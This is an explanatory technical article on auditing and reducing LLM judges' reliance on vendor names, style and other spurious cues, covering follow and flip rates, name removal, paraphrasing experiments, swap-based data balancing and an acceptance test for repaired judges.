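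| Judge | Original accuracy | Generic sentence added | Task reasoning added | Answers moved to step 30 by task reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, first run | 100.0% | 70.4% | 2.3% | 26 of 310 |
| 1.5B, second run | 99.7% | 40.5% | 0.6% | 0 of 309 |
| 8B, first run | 99.7% | 86.5% | 64.0% | 7 of 309 |
| 8B, second run | 99.7% | 98.4% | 68.8% | 7 of 309 |
| 8B, untuned | 51.4% | 50.5% | 46.9% | 1 of 159 |

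A judge that always picked the last step that had reasoning would have moved every answer to step 30. The tuned judges moved none of their answers there with the generic sentence and at most 8.4% with the task reasoning. From the follow rate alone, these judges would have seemed almost unaffected by the cue, but they lost 31 to 99 points with the task reasoning.

The extra text itself explains only a small part of the loss. A classifier that reads each step separately, and so can't detect where the reasoning stops, lost nine points. The two second-run judges lost no points when the researchers added the generic sentence before the error instead, which left the stopping point unchanged.

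The follow rate is low partly because its definition is strict. In the first run of the 1.5B model, 216 of the 304 lost answers landed on step 29, one step short of the new stopping point. The model had probably learned something about the end of the reasoning that the simple rule doesn't capture. The kind of change also matters. The generic sentence lowered the second 8B run's score by only 1.3 points, so an auditor who tried nothing else would have missed most of that run's dependence.

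*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) makes a related distinction between features that are necessary for a label and features that are sufficient for it. In "not good", the word "not" is necessary for the negative meaning, because removing it makes the phrase positive. It isn't sufficient, because adding it to "bad" doesn't make the phrase negative. For a judge, removing a name tests whether the name is necessary for the verdict, and swapping it onto a different text tests whether it is sufficient to make that text win.

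A pairwise judge that depends on names without following them would show a high flip rate, a net follow rate near zero and a loss of accuracy. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 180 of 200 pairs. After a tag swap, 60 verdicts change, 30 towards the vendor's name and 30 away from it, and agreement falls to 132 pairs. If exchanging placebo names changes only 12 verdicts, instability can't explain the other 48 changes. The judge may, for example, have learned to check each vendor's work for different faults, so after the swap it checks for the wrong ones. No audit has yet reported this pattern for names.

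### Whether a source's record is evidence

A vendor with a good record could object that a judge ought to use it. If A won 70 of its last 100 comparisons with B, ignoring that record throws away information. For prediction, this is correct. Suppose the content of a new pair favours B by 2 to 1. If the record applies to this kind of task and the content is independent evidence, the odds that A wins are

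(70/30) × (1/2) = 1.17

A still has a 54% chance, so a judge that uses the record picks A, while a judge that reads only the work picks B. The first judge would pick B only if the content favoured B by more than 2.33 to 1.

A is the better guess if the purpose is to predict which answer an annotator preferred. But using the record to find out whether A's work is better than B's is circular, because the earlier result becomes part of the new one. Suppose B has improved and the two are now equal. In 100 new pairs, the content favours each of them 50 times, always by 2 to 1. A judge that reads only the content splits the wins 50:50. A judge that also uses the record gives A all 100 wins, because the odds for A are 4.67 to 1 when the content favours A and still 1.17 to 1 when it favours B.

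Adding those verdicts to the old record turns 70:30 into 170:30. B would then win a comparison only if the content favoured it by more than 5.67 to 1. A team that trusts the old record can still combine it with the new 50:50 result after the judging, so that the record counts only once and everyone can see how much it contributed.

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) explains that a feature can help predict a label even though changing the feature shouldn't change the label. In its example, reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi, so the word "pizza" helps predict a positive review. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in an enthusiastic review leaves it just as enthusiastic. Eisenstein argues that statistics alone can't identify such features and that someone who understands the task has to decide which they are. When a judge compares the quality of two answers, changing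 the vendor's name shouldn't change the verdict.

Names should therefore stay hidden when the verdict is supposed to measure the work itself, as in leaderboards, vendor comparisons, training rewards and peer review. Popov describes an experiment by Huber and colleagues in which human referees rated the same paper higher, including for clarity, when it carried a Nobel laureate's name. A famous name may be a reason to expect a clear paper, but it doesn't change how clear the text is.

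In other tasks, a judge can fairly use names because the question is partly about the source. A judge that predicts which advertisement customers will choose should see the brand, since the customers will see it too. A judge that checks whether packaging has the correct logo has to read the logo. A code reviewer deciding how much testing a change needs can use the coding agent's past bug rate, as long as that rate comes from tests and not from the reviewer's own verdicts.

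In such cases, a positive net follow rate can be justified, so the auditor should check whether the name influences the judge more than its record warrants. If the name has a 70:30 record, the judge should pick it when the content favours the other side by less than 2.33 to 1. If the judge still picks it when the content favours the other side by 5 to 1, the judge is giving the name too much weight.

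## Reducing a judge's reliance on names

The easiest way to stop a judge from relying on names is to hide them. Changing the training data takes more work, but it is necessary when names can't be removed completely or when there is a good reason to show them to the judge.

### Removing the names

An engineer can delete a name line from the prompt template in minutes, but the team should also delete it from the training data and retrain the judge, so that the training examples match the prompts it sees in use. Labels such as "Answer 1" and "Answer 2" are safe if the order is random. A fixed alias is not safe, because if "Vendor K" always stands for the same company, answers with that alias win exactly as often as answers with the company's name did, and the judge can learn to rely on the alias just as easily.

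Names inside the answers take more work to remove. A team knows which vendors it is comparing, so it can search for their names and product names and replace them with a neutral phrase such as "the assistant". But *LLM Unbranding* (Ożóg, Wojciechowska et al., 2026), a study of how to stop chatbots from bringing up brands unnecessarily, points out that slogans, phrasing and product descriptions can identify a brand without its name. A contoured bottle with a red label and white script still suggests Coca-Cola. Masking the logo in a product photograph has the same limit, because the packaging may be just as recognisable.

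Style is even harder to remove. A word-frequency classifier identified the source of nearly every description in EmoPrefer. Training such a classifier on the anonymised data shows whether a judge could still identify sources from their wording.

When the names have to stay visible, a team can tell the judge to ignore them. Evidence on other biases suggests that this helps modestly. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, told six judges to ignore length and position, and average agreement with human labels on four benchmarks rose from 0.568 to 0.617. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results gave 0.600 without any special instruction. "Proof before preference" affected labels much more, but mainly by turning verdicts into ties.

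### Rewriting the text automatically

A team that doesn't know which words are causing the problem might try rewriting every training text. Mateos Salles tested this by planting tokens in short film reviews, then running the reviews through either language models that paraphrased them or software that corrected their grammar. The table shows the percentage of planted tokens that survived. The last column is for two grammar correctors used together.

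| Planted token | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B | Mistral-7B | Grammar correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML tag | 7 | 3 | – | – |
| Exclamation marks | 10 | 5 | – | – |
| Date | 12 | 11 | – | – |
| Colour | 16 | 6 | – | – |
| Country | 19 | 21 | – | – |
| Amazon | 64 | 42 | 73 | 76 |
| Harvard | 62 | 47 | 73 | 81 |
| Houston | 67 | 51 | 77 | 71 |
| Shakespeare | 75 | 61 | 82 | 79 |

The paraphrasers tended to drop tokens that made no sense in the review and keep those that could fit into a sentence. One review ended with the colour "Aquamarine", and the paraphrase used it as the film's title. A vendor's name in a real answer already fits its sentence, so a paraphraser should be even less likely to drop it. Grammar correction is worse at removing names because a name is not a grammatical error.

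The large gap between country names and Houston may be partly due to how the rates were calculated. The first five rows come from a separate test in which only one of the two classes had tokens. If those rates count all the reviews, including those without tokens, the true survival rates are twice as high. A low rate can also be misleading. Gemma-7B kept "Amazon" in only 11% of reviews, mainly because its paraphrases were often incomplete.

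Mateos Salles then tested whether the surviving tokens still affected a classifier trained on the paraphrased reviews. For the token types in the first five rows, adding the token to test reviews produced wrong predictions 18.8% of the time, compared with 50.1% without paraphrasing. He regards the remaining 18.8% as a vulnerability, but it may include ordinary errors, in which case paraphrasing may have removed nearly all of the effect. The rate of wrong predictions was about the same for HTML tags as for country names, which survived far more often, and this classifier misclassified 20% to 24% of reviews with no planted tokens.

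The result was much clearer for proper nouns and similar tokens, and paraphrasing failed on these, the tokens most like a vendor's name. Mateos Salles took eight cases where at least 75% of the tokens had survived paraphrasing, with one token linked to positive reviews and another to negative ones. He tuned the classifier on the paraphrased reviews with LoRA at rank 16, then added the token for the opposite label to each test review. Between 62% and 85% of predictions changed, and in some cases accuracy fell to 3% or less. Because he chose cases where most tokens survived, the experiment doesn't show how many names have to survive before they cause harm. *Paraphrasing Away Malicious Tokens*, a workshop paper on the same kind of planted tokens, also calls paraphrasing only a partial defence.

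Rewriting answers can also make their labels wrong, because the labels refer to the original wording. For example, a paraphraser may fix a mistake in the losing answer or add one to the winner. Replacing known names directly takes less work and leaves the rest of the answer unchanged. If a team paraphrases to hide style as well as names, it should have people relabel a sample of the rewritten pairs.

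### Making the name uninformative

A team can leave names visible and still remove the link between name and winner. For every training pair, it adds a second copy with the names exchanged and keeps the same answer as the winner. Suppose the content of the winning answer gives it log-odds of s, and the favoured name adds v to whichever answer carries it. The winner has the name in one copy and the loser has it in the other, so the training loss for the two copies is

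L = −ln σ(s + v) − ln σ(s − v)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) converts log-odds into a probability. The loss changes with v at the rate

dL/dv = σ(s + v) − σ(s − v)

This is zero when v is zero and otherwise has the same sign as v. Training therefore shrinks an existing preference for or against the name, including one inherited from the base model, and does not push the judge toward a new one. The result holds for every pair, however good or bad the content clues are.

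In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, the best predictor gave the name 2.20 log-odds and the content 1.10. On data with both copies of each pair, that predictor's average loss is 0.99, worse than the 0.69 from guessing. Setting the name's weight to zero reduces the loss to 0.56.

When v is small, a pair that the judge rates 50/50 pushes v towards zero about 25 times as strongly as a pair on which it gives the right answer a 99% probability. A balanced dataset of easy pairs could therefore leave a slight brand preference almost unchanged, and a slight preference is enough to decide close comparisons.

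To avoid doubling the training data, the team can assign the two names at random instead of making a second copy of each pair. A name then doesn't predict the winner on average, but in 1,000 pairs it could still be attached to the winner anywhere from 47% to 53% of the time by chance. Keeping two copies of each pair, with the names swapped, removes this imbalance completely. For images, the team swaps the logos and saves both versions.

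None of this affects style, because changing a tag doesn't change which source wrote the text. To deal with style, the team has to balance the wins within each pair of sources. If vendor A beat vendor B in 70 of 100 comparisons, the team can keep 30 wins for each and discard the other 40 comparisons. Or it can keep all 100 and give B's wins more weight, which provides about as much statistical information as 84 equally weighted comparisons.

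Balancing makes labelling errors matter more. Suppose A was actually better in 80 of the 100 comparisons and annotators got 10% of them wrong. A would have 74 recorded wins, two of them mistakes, and B would have 26, eight of them mistakes. Giving each vendor's wins half the total weight raises the share of wrong labels from 10% to about 17%. Before giving the weaker vendor's wins extra weight, the team should therefore have people recheck them. Balancing is still more promising than penalising the correlation in the training loss, a method that left the content score at chance on EmoPrefer.

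Balancing one feature can also leave other clues in the data. Li and colleagues tested reward models that had never seen the images on pairs chosen so that the longer answer won half the time. Accuracy fell only slightly, so the models were using clues in the text other than length. After balancing, a team should refit its content-blind probe and rerun the classifier that identifies sources.

### What newer judges train on

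Developers have trained some judges on rearranged copies of the training data since at least 2023. Zhu and colleagues trained JudgeLM with "swap augmentation", which exchanges the positions of the two answers and their scores to match. This makes position uninformative, but a name that moves with its answer still predicts the winner just as well. To make both position and name uninformative, a team needs four copies of each pair, with both name arrangements in both orders.

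Another JudgeLM technique, "reference drop", is useful here. Judges trained only with reference answers, or only without them, did badly when tested the other way, so Zhu and colleagues removed the reference from a random share of the training examples. Removing the name line from a random share of examples should likewise prepare a judge to work with or without names.

More recent methods create new answers as well as rearranging old ones. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) trained judges to decide whether a single response meets a criterion, such as being free of hallucinations. For each training response, they had DeepSeek-V3.2 answer the same query with a response that should get the opposite label. DeepSeek-R1 then compared the two responses in both orders, and the researchers added the pair to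 the training data only if both verdicts were as intended. They wanted the responses to differ on the criterion and as little as possible otherwise, so that length and style would not predict the label.

The researchers trained a separate LoRA adapter on Qwen3-8B for each of six criteria. Adding the new pairs raised average macro-F1, which counts the two labels equally, from 87.9 to 90.4, with gains on all six criteria. Training one adapter on single responses and another on pairs, then averaging their weights, gave only 86.6.

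Zangooei and colleagues did not test names. Their method could also give the judge a new clue to a response's source, because DeepSeek writes all the added responses. If most of the original responses fail the criterion, most of the added ones will pass, and the judge could learn to favour DeepSeek's style. Starting with equal numbers of passing and failing responses avoids this.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a way to train reward models to ignore irrelevant features. The method takes two answers to one question, pairs them with an unrelated question and labels the result a tie. If a model has learned to reward bullet points, these ties teach it not to reward them when the content is irrelevant. The natural equivalent for names is to put the same text under two names and label the pair a tie. The content is identical, so the pair counters a name preference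 as strongly as any pair can. Too many of these examples might teach the judge to call ties too often, so a team should also check the judge's tie rate.

Li and colleagues instead reweighted existing examples. They trained a text-only reward model alongside the main one and gave more weight to the pairs that the text-only model got wrong, since the image is most likely to help with those. Average accuracy on datasets other than the training set rose from 68.1% to 78.5%. For names, the content-blind probe could replace the text-only model, and the pairs it gets wrong would get more weight. Those pairs also contain a high share of labelling errors, so they need the same rechecking as the weaker vendor's wins.

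### Two cases where tuning reduced reliance on surface features

Mukherjee and Sitaram fine-tuned four judges with LoRA on 256 human labels and tested them on three benchmarks. One was the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer is designed to look better. They also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the judge's internal signals without changing the judge. The table shows agreement with human labels and the accuracy of a classifier that sees only the lengths of the answers.

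| Benchmark | Untuned judges | Length only | Probe | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.437 | 0.80 | 0.774 | 0.881 |
| JudgeBench | 0.547 | 0.52 | 0.537 | 0.537 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.667 | 0.51 | 0.592 | 0.753 |

Always choosing the shorter answer scores about 0.80 on LLMBar, so the large gain there may overstate how much tuning repaired the judges. The untuned judges probably preferred longer answers, and the tuned ones may have learned mostly to prefer shorter ones. The smaller gain on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons, is better evidence that tuning taught the judges something about content, because length is useless for picking the right answer there. LoRA didn't help at all on JudgeBench, where length is also nearly useless.

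The probe's results are some evidence that judges have better information than their verdicts reflect. In a larger test on LLMBar with 50 judges, a probe still reached 0.686 after Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, compared with 0.507 for one trained on shuffled labels. A probe takes little compute and doesn't change the judge, but it needs labels from the same kind of data it will be used on. A probe trained on LLMBar did badly on RewardBench 2.

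Removing a bias doesn't necessarily make a judge more accurate. Mukherjee and Sitaram found the direction that represents length in the judges' internal signals and removed it. The length bias disappeared, but agreement with human labels stayed the same. A team could try this with names, but should measure accuracy separately.

The second case comes from vision-language models that answer questions about pictures. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 kinds of misleading visual cue from questions that GPT-4o answered wrongly. For example, a person holding an umbrella in sunshine can lead a model to answer that it is raining. Each cue comes with one original image and ten synthetic ones. They tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B with LoRA at rank 16 on some of the cues and tested it on others, so the model couldn't succeed by memorising particular cues.

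| Training data | Accuracy on unseen cues | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Original images with misleading cues | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Synthetic images with misleading cues | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Synthetic and ordinary questions together | 64.8% | 74.5% |

The rise from 35.2% to 78.4% is large, though each test set had only about 25 original images and the result is averaged over five splits. Llama-3.2-11B improved by a similar amount, from 41.6% to 80.0%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73.4% to 56.8%.

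Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned to pay attention to the whole scene. They may instead have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, which worked well in training because the cue in the synthetic images always pointed to a wrong answer. That would also explain why the models did worse on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Adding ordinary questions recovered about half of Qwen's loss but lost about a third of its gain. Without fine-tuning, a prompt that warned about misleading cues raised Qwen's accuracy on all 124 original images from 37.9% to 51.6% and didn't reduce its accuracy on ordinary questions.

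LLMBar and SpuriVerse both replace a cue that usually helps with one that usually misleads, and a model can adapt by reversing its preference. A team could make the same mistake with names by training only on pairs that the famous vendor lost. In the formula above, v would become negative, and the judge would mark that vendor down. The two-copy method avoids this because it puts the name on the winner exactly half the time.

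### An acceptance test

The team should write down its tests and pass marks before it trains the repaired judge. It should also set aside some names as well as some pairs, since a judge can learn to ignore the names in its training data and still rely on new ones. The tests below use pairs for which several people agreed on the better answer. The five-point limits are judgement calls, and a judge that ranks close competitors may need tighter ones.

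| Test | What the judge sees | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting tags | The favoured name on the better answer, then on the worse one | The 95% interval for the net follow rate lies between −5% and +5% |
| Unseen names | The same pairs with names absent from all the fine-tuning data | The same limits for each name |
| Placebo comparison | The same pairs with two invented names, exchanged | The real names' flip rate is at most five points above the placebo rate |
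| Untagged items | The same pairs without names, before and after the repair | The 95% interval for the change in accuracy excludes a loss of more than five points |
| Style | Untagged pairs in which the usual loser wrote the better answer | The judge gets more than half right |

On pairs with an agreed winner, the net follow rate is the judge's accuracy when the name is on the better answer minus its accuracy when the name is on the worse one. If a judge scores 83% in the first case and 79% in the second, its net follow rate is 4%. The limit applies in both directions, so a judge that has started to mark down answers with the famous name also fails the test.

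The untagged test catches repairs that damage the judge's general performance. SpuriVerse's 14-point loss on ordinary questions would count as a failure. In one experiment, Mukherjee and Sitaram fully fine-tuned a 24-billion-parameter judge on 3,349 labels, and its agreement on safety comparisons fell from 0.716 to 0.569, which would also fail the test. They hadn't adjusted the training settings, so a more careful run might have avoided the loss, but a team would want to know about it before using the judge.

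Small samples make the test too hard to pass. If 10% of verdicts flip, a judge with no name preference has about a 22% chance of meeting the first condition with 200 pairs. With 420 pairs, the chance is 80%.

Repeated attempts make the test easier to pass by luck. A judge whose true net follow rate is exactly 5% has a 2.5% chance of passing the first condition. If a team tries five such judges on fresh samples, the chance that at least one passes is about 12%. The team should experiment on one set of pairs and keep another for a single final test.

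The next fix depends on which test the judge fails. If it passes on trained names but fails on unseen ones, the team can add more names to the balanced data, including invented ones. If it fails only on untagged items, the repair probably overcorrected or the training data lacked examples without names. The team can then add ordinary and untagged pairs. If it fails only the style test, the team should balance winners within each pair of sources. Changing the LoRA rank is a poor substitute for any of these fixes because its effect on shortcuts varied between models and datasets. If the judge still follows names after several rounds, the team should hide the names in production or use a different judge.
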